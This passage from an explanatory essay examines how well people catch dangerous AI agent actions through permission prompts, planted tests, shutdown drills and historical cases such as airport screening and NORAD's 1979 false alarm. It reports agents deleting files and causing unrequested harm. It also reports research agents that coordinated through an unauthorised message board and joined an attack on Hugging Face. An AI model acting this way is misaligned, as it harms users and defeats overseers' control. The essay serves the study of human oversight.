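The time limit probably has the opposite effect, because six seconds per command leaves little time to read the log. Players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose towards the end of a run. The later rise could be fatigue, but a run lasts only a minute, and players may have rushed as the clock ran down. Anthropic mentions no time limit for the testers, but they had a task to finish, and each prompt interrupted it.

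The players were volunteers, and many probably came from the technology forum Hacker News, where the game attracted attention. People who choose to play a game about computer security may know more about the subject than the average paid tester, and they want a good score.

All these differences are present at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributes. The obvious next step is to randomise them within the game. Half the players could see one threat in 50 commands instead of one in three, and half of each group could play without a warning. Tens of thousands of runs would make the separate effects easy to measure.

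Approval also depends on the kind of request. In Yan's group, only 12 percent refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 79 percent refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some approvals may not be mistakes, since a person can decide on the spot that travel insurance is a good idea.

People's responses also depended on the permission system around the prompt. Another group first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and mostly chose "ask me". When the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided everything case by case. This was not a clean randomised comparison, because Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules, who saw only the requests their rules sent to them. But the difference is a reason not to assume that a catch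 rate measured under one permission system applies to another.

### What happens in real sessions

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use and considers this a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate could be just as high if users read every prompt and nearly all the requests were safe.

Suppose users receive 10,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and refuse 300. The approval rate is 97 percent whether those refusals include all ten dangerous commands or none of them, but the catch rate is 100 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

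Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject it because they prefer another approach. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, but only 34 percent said they do so when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Refusals therefore largely reflect disagreements about the work.

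Agents take many dangerous actions without prompting the user for approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 reports, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover real misses but not the commands that users stopped, so they can't be used to calculate a catch rate either.

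Users who stop approving commands one by one may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions let all of its actions run without asking them in more than 40 percent of sessions. But they interrupted it more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. An experiment that offers only "approve" and "refuse" can't measure these interruptions.

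Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

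This figure is the closest of all these to what a company wants to know, because it concerns real harm. But it covers only flagged sessions, and how sessions are selected for flagging could create the difference. Suppose the two modes are equally safe, with serious harm in 12 of 10,000 sessions each. If the safety system flags 190 manual sessions, including the 12 harmful ones, the rate is 6.3 percent. If it flags 500 auto mode sessions, again including the 12 harmful ones, perhaps because blocked commands also trigger flags, the rate is 2.4 percent.

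Users also choose their own mode, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The grading model could have misjudged what the user wanted, the same error that caused most of the earlier classifier's misses. The harm figures leave out every dangerous command that a user refused, so they can't be used to calculate how often users catch such commands.

### Measuring a real catch rate

To measure the catch rate in real use, researchers would need a random sample of the prompts that users saw, with a record of what was on the screen, what the user had asked for and whether the user approved. People who understood the project would then judge which commands were dangerous, without knowing what the user had decided. Researchers would also need to record which actions the agent took without asking, because there could be few bad approvals even if the agent took many unchecked actions.

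The sample would have to be large. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, it takes 100,000 prompts to find 100 dangerous ones. Even then, a catch rate of 14 percent would have a confidence interval of about 9 to 22 percent. A classifier could reduce the work. The fast first stage of the earlier version of Anthropic's classifier flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. At that rate, the judges would read about 8,600 prompts instead of 100,000. They would also have to check a random sample of the rest, or they would learn only about dangers the classifier can detect.

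Researchers could then show the same commands to people in a simulator, after the same run of ordinary prompts, and compare the overall catch rates and the types of command people missed most often. Predictive validity would take much longer to test because each developer would encounter few dangerous commands at work.

*SWE-chat* (2026) provides some of the data needed for this comparison. It collects logs from developers who agree to share their sessions with coding agents, and by September 2026 it held 2 million agent actions from more than 700 public code projects. If one in 1,000 of those actions were dangerous, there would be about 2,000 dangerous actions to study. But developers who publish their code and share their logs may have fewer secrets to protect than a bank's programmers, and they know that strangers may read what they approved.

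## Can operators be tested during real work?

Measuring a catch rate from ordinary records is slow because someone first has to find the few dangerous cases. A *planted test* avoids that search. Researchers or managers insert a fake case with a known answer into an operator's normal work, log the response, and withdraw the case before anyone acts on it. Anthropic planted dangerous permission requests in a similar way, but in a study environment. In a true planted test, the operator is on shift and, as far as they know, the case could be real.

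At the remote assistance centre in Novi, for example, a manager could send a worker a recording of a stopped school bus among the prompts from cars on the road. No car would be waiting for the answer, so a mistake could not hurt a child. The test might still make a real car wait a few seconds longer while the worker dealt with the recording.

### Weapons projected into real bags

Many airports test screeners during real work with *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine's software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.

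*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1,199,838 threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to add a threat image to 2.9 percent of bags, and the screeners knew the system monitored their performance.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. In 1,184 of these tests at the X-ray machines, screeners found the item 79 percent of the time. Screeners who scored higher on projections also did better in the covert tests. When a screener's projection score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the item were about 1.46 times as high, equivalent to a chance of about 85 percent instead of 79 percent.

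This is evidence of predictive validity, but it is not strictly a prediction, because Buser and colleagues averaged each screener's projection scores from the six months before and after the covert test. Staff discussed the test result with the screener afterwards, which could have changed the later scores. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and none in another.

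Screeners found a larger share of the projections than of the real items, so the projections do not have absolute validity. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who catches 90 percent of projections to catch 90 percent of actual threats. The 79 percent average isn't a fixed measure of skill either, because the airport could raise or lower it by changing the mix of easy and hard covert tests. The odds of success in the hardest tests were about 0.12 times those in the easiest, so a screener who passed 90 percent of the easiest would pass about 52 percent of the hardest.

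Nobody can calculate *d′* from these data, because the machines did not record false alarms in a usable form. They counted how often screeners rejected bags without a projection, but many of the rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Some airports show images of whole bags instead of projecting items into real ones. These airports can include bags known to be harmless and count how many the screeners reject.

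### Cancers slipped into routine screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, planted breast scans in the normal work of a hospital in Boston. They chose 50 scans with a visible cancer and 50 without, gave them made-up names and identity numbers, and added them to the queue over nine months. Fourteen radiologists took part, with only one reading each scan. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted scan, the researchers revealed that it was a test. No radiologist reported recognising one beforehand.

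Nine months after the last planted scan, six of the same radiologists read all 100 planted scans in a laboratory session of about three hours. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas.

| | On the job | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal scans wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |
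| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers on the job. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 could be detected. Readers had a lower criterion in the laboratory, meaning they flagged scans more readily when cancer was common, as in other experiments on prevalence. They may also have been better at telling scans with cancer from scans without it, but with only 50 scans of each kind on the job, the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

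The settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues would have expected this to make people less careful, so they attribute the extra misses on the job mainly to the rarity of cancer. They could not separate the two influences by matching prevalence across the settings. Staff would have noticed at once if half the scans in the clinic had shown cancer, and a laboratory session with 50 cancers at 1 percent prevalence would need 5,000 scans, or about 150 hours of reading per person at the pace of the original session.

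The 30 percent is also not the hospital's real miss rate, because the researchers picked cancers of varied type and difficulty, including some from old scans that a radiologist had originally passed as normal. With 50 cancers, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 44 percent. Even this much precision took a lot of ordinary work. The radiologists read roughly 7,000 real scans in the same period, judging by how far the planted cases raised the prevalence.

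### How planting changes the job

A planted test keeps the real screen, the real workload and the habits operators form over months on the job, which a simulator can't reproduce. But it also makes failures more common. Evans and colleagues raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent, which they thought was too small a change to matter. Airports deliberately raise prevalence much further to keep screeners alert.

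At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about one in every 34 bags showed screeners a projected weapon or other prohibited item. The screeners' scores measure how well they perform when projections are that frequent. If the airport switched the projections off, screeners would probably miss more real weapons, and the airport would no longer have the measurements it could use to detect the change.

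Staff can also learn to recognise the fakes. Buser and colleagues report that screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of projected images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may make the system less effective. Catch rates at the European airport rose over the four years, either because screeners became more skilled or because they had seen the same items before. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year, so screeners had plenty of time to become familiar with the rest.

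The instant feedback creates a more worrying problem. A screener who presses the button and learns that no image was projected may relax and assume the bag is safe, when they should be looking for a real weapon.

Fake failures by an AI agent would be harder to disguise than a knife planted in a suitcase. A fake request to delete files has to fit the user's project and the agent's recent work, or the user may reject it simply because it makes no sense. A company can also plant only the failures it has thought of. It could learn how often users catch a familiar kind of dangerous deletion, but not how often they would catch a mistake that no agent has yet made.

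### A real fault in child welfare

Sometimes a system fails by accident and leaves records good enough to study. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

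The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong information, because database queries had returned zeros instead of the correct values. The researchers worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the one the worker saw. Most of the errors were small.

Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that should not have been. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The follow-up visits supported these choices. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

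The workers corrected individual decisions without discovering the fault, and they did not necessarily realise that a score was wrong. They could still hear the call and look up the family's records, including information that the tool had misread as zero. A worker who saw a long history of earlier problems might have investigated regardless of the score. Whether the worker noticed the error makes no difference to a child at risk, but it matters to a company that hopes its operators will report a faulty system.

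The result looks much better than the laboratory evidence on over-reliance. In the nursing study, for example, misleading AI predictions made people considerably worse at judging which patients were in danger. Most of those participants were students, whereas the county's workers had learned the job before the tool arrived and also had time to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduced it.

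But the two studies measured different things. The nursing study compared people's judgements with and without AI. The county's data compare right and wrong scores, and nobody knows what the workers would have done in the same cases without a score. Suppose they would have investigated 40 percent of the wrongly labelled cases. The label would then have caused 17 extra investigations per 100 of these cases, even though workers overrode it more often when it was wrong. The study therefore shows that the workers did not follow the tool blindly, but not that it had no influence on them.

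De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found a different pattern among Maryland judges, who received sentencing recommendations containing real human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to accept ones that were too lenient for violent offences. In Allegheny County, workers mostly corrected errors that would have left a child without help. Which mistakes people catch may depend on which outcome they most want to avoid, so the catch rate for errors in one direction is a poor guide to the rate for errors in the other.

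An ethical trial could not have deliberately given workers false scores about children, so research of this kind depends on organisations that record what operators saw and admit faults when they find them. De-Arteaga and colleagues say such faults are fairly common, but it is unusual for an organisation to be open about them.

### Shutdown drills

An organisation can also test a working system openly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article from November 2026, calls for "stand-down drills". In these drills, an organisation orders an AI agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to other systems and is no longer doing anything.

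At the hospital with the AI scheduling agent, a manager might announce that the operator will stop the agent at 3 p.m. on a quiet day. Observers would time how long the operator took to send the command and how long the agent took to finish its last action. They would also check whether any changes were still waiting to go through and whether staff could complete the next day's list by hand. A drill like this could have revealed that Summer Yue could not stop OpenClaw from her phone. Like other announced tests, it would not have shown whether she would notice the deletions.

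The article argues that organisations should test agents as a team. A drill that stops one agent could miss others that have taken over its task. The article describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI research agents, meant to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that agents can cooperate in ways nobody intended, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an order to stop.

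Few companies seem to rehearse AI failures. CIO Talk Network, which runs discussions for executives, cites a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 security professionals. In it, 8 percent said their company ran AI incident drills regularly, and nearly two thirds said their company had never run one. This appears to be the 2026 State of Cybersecurity survey by ISACA, an association for IT security and audit professionals, which matches in size and subject.

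The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* reports that 21 percent of ISACA's 147 Indian respondents said their organisations ran such exercises regularly, and 49 percent said they had run none. In Europe, 71 percent had run none, according to ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink*.

These exercises are broader than shutdown drills. They can cover data leaks through AI systems, or criminals who use AI to write convincing emails, so a company could be among the 8 percent without having practised stopping an agent. But 20 percent of the Indian respondents said their organisations included AI in wider cybersecurity exercises, and a count of AI drills alone would leave those exercises out.

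In a separate poll that asked more directly about shutdowns, ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 professionals in security, auditing and related fields. Only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, while 56 percent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. Some of their colleagues may know, but finding them during an incident could take time.

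### Consent and blame

Covert tests require some deception, because a warning before each one would defeat the purpose. Evans and colleagues got written consent in advance from all 14 radiologists, who were not told which scans would be false. Knowing about the tests may have made them more careful than usual, but it is hard to stay on guard for nine months with only about eight false scans per person.

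Consent means less when the tests are a condition of employment. Airport screeners know about the projections, but they can hardly refuse them and keep their jobs. Passengers and patients usually haven't agreed to the tests at all, so a planted case must not change how anyone treats them or delay urgent work.

The results can also harm the people tested. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. A penalty is fair only if the score is reliable, meaning it mostly reflects real differences between people and not luck in which images they saw. *Reliability* runs from 0 to 1, and Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 159 projections per screener in the first six months of their data. It took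 324 in the last six months, because most people scored so highly that it was hard to tell them apart, and 82 percent of screeners had seen fewer projections than that.

Covert tests are even less suitable for judging individuals, because screeners in the study took an average of only about 2.5 each. If every screener took three tests and had the same 79 percent chance of passing each one, about half would fail at least one. Punishing those who failed would mostly punish people for bad luck. The airport could instead combine the results across all staff to find which items or machines cause the most misses.

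### A simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system by mistake, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US government's auditors.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow reached the regular display. It calls the common account, that someone loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. The U.S. Space Force says the test was supposed to use an offline backup system. Investigators could not reproduce the exact fault after months of work, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

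Ten fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, the former defence secretary Robert Gates describes how a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski waited for confirmation before telling the president. A minute before he planned to call, he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches.

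Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites a US diplomatic account from the time, which said no strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert status. American diplomats had a reason to play down the incident, because Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had complained to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

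Nobody had meant to test the officers, but they faced a false case that they had good reason to think was real. Like the child-welfare workers, they had other information to check it against. But there was no reliable way to withdraw the false case before anyone acted on it. NORAD later spent $16 million to move its software testing to a separate site.

Moving a planted test to a separate site would take it out of the real work that makes it useful. The test case therefore needs a label that the operator can't see but every later system can recognise. Evans and colleagues similarly blocked their false scans from official reports. This is harder with AI agents, because one may leave the label out when it summarises a test case, and another may then act on the summary. The Eurasia Review article recommends removing labels in trials to see whether the false information still gets blocked. Before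 planting an imaginary patient in the scheduling agent's list, the hospital could run such a trial to check that no theatre, ward or pharmacy starts to prepare for the operation.
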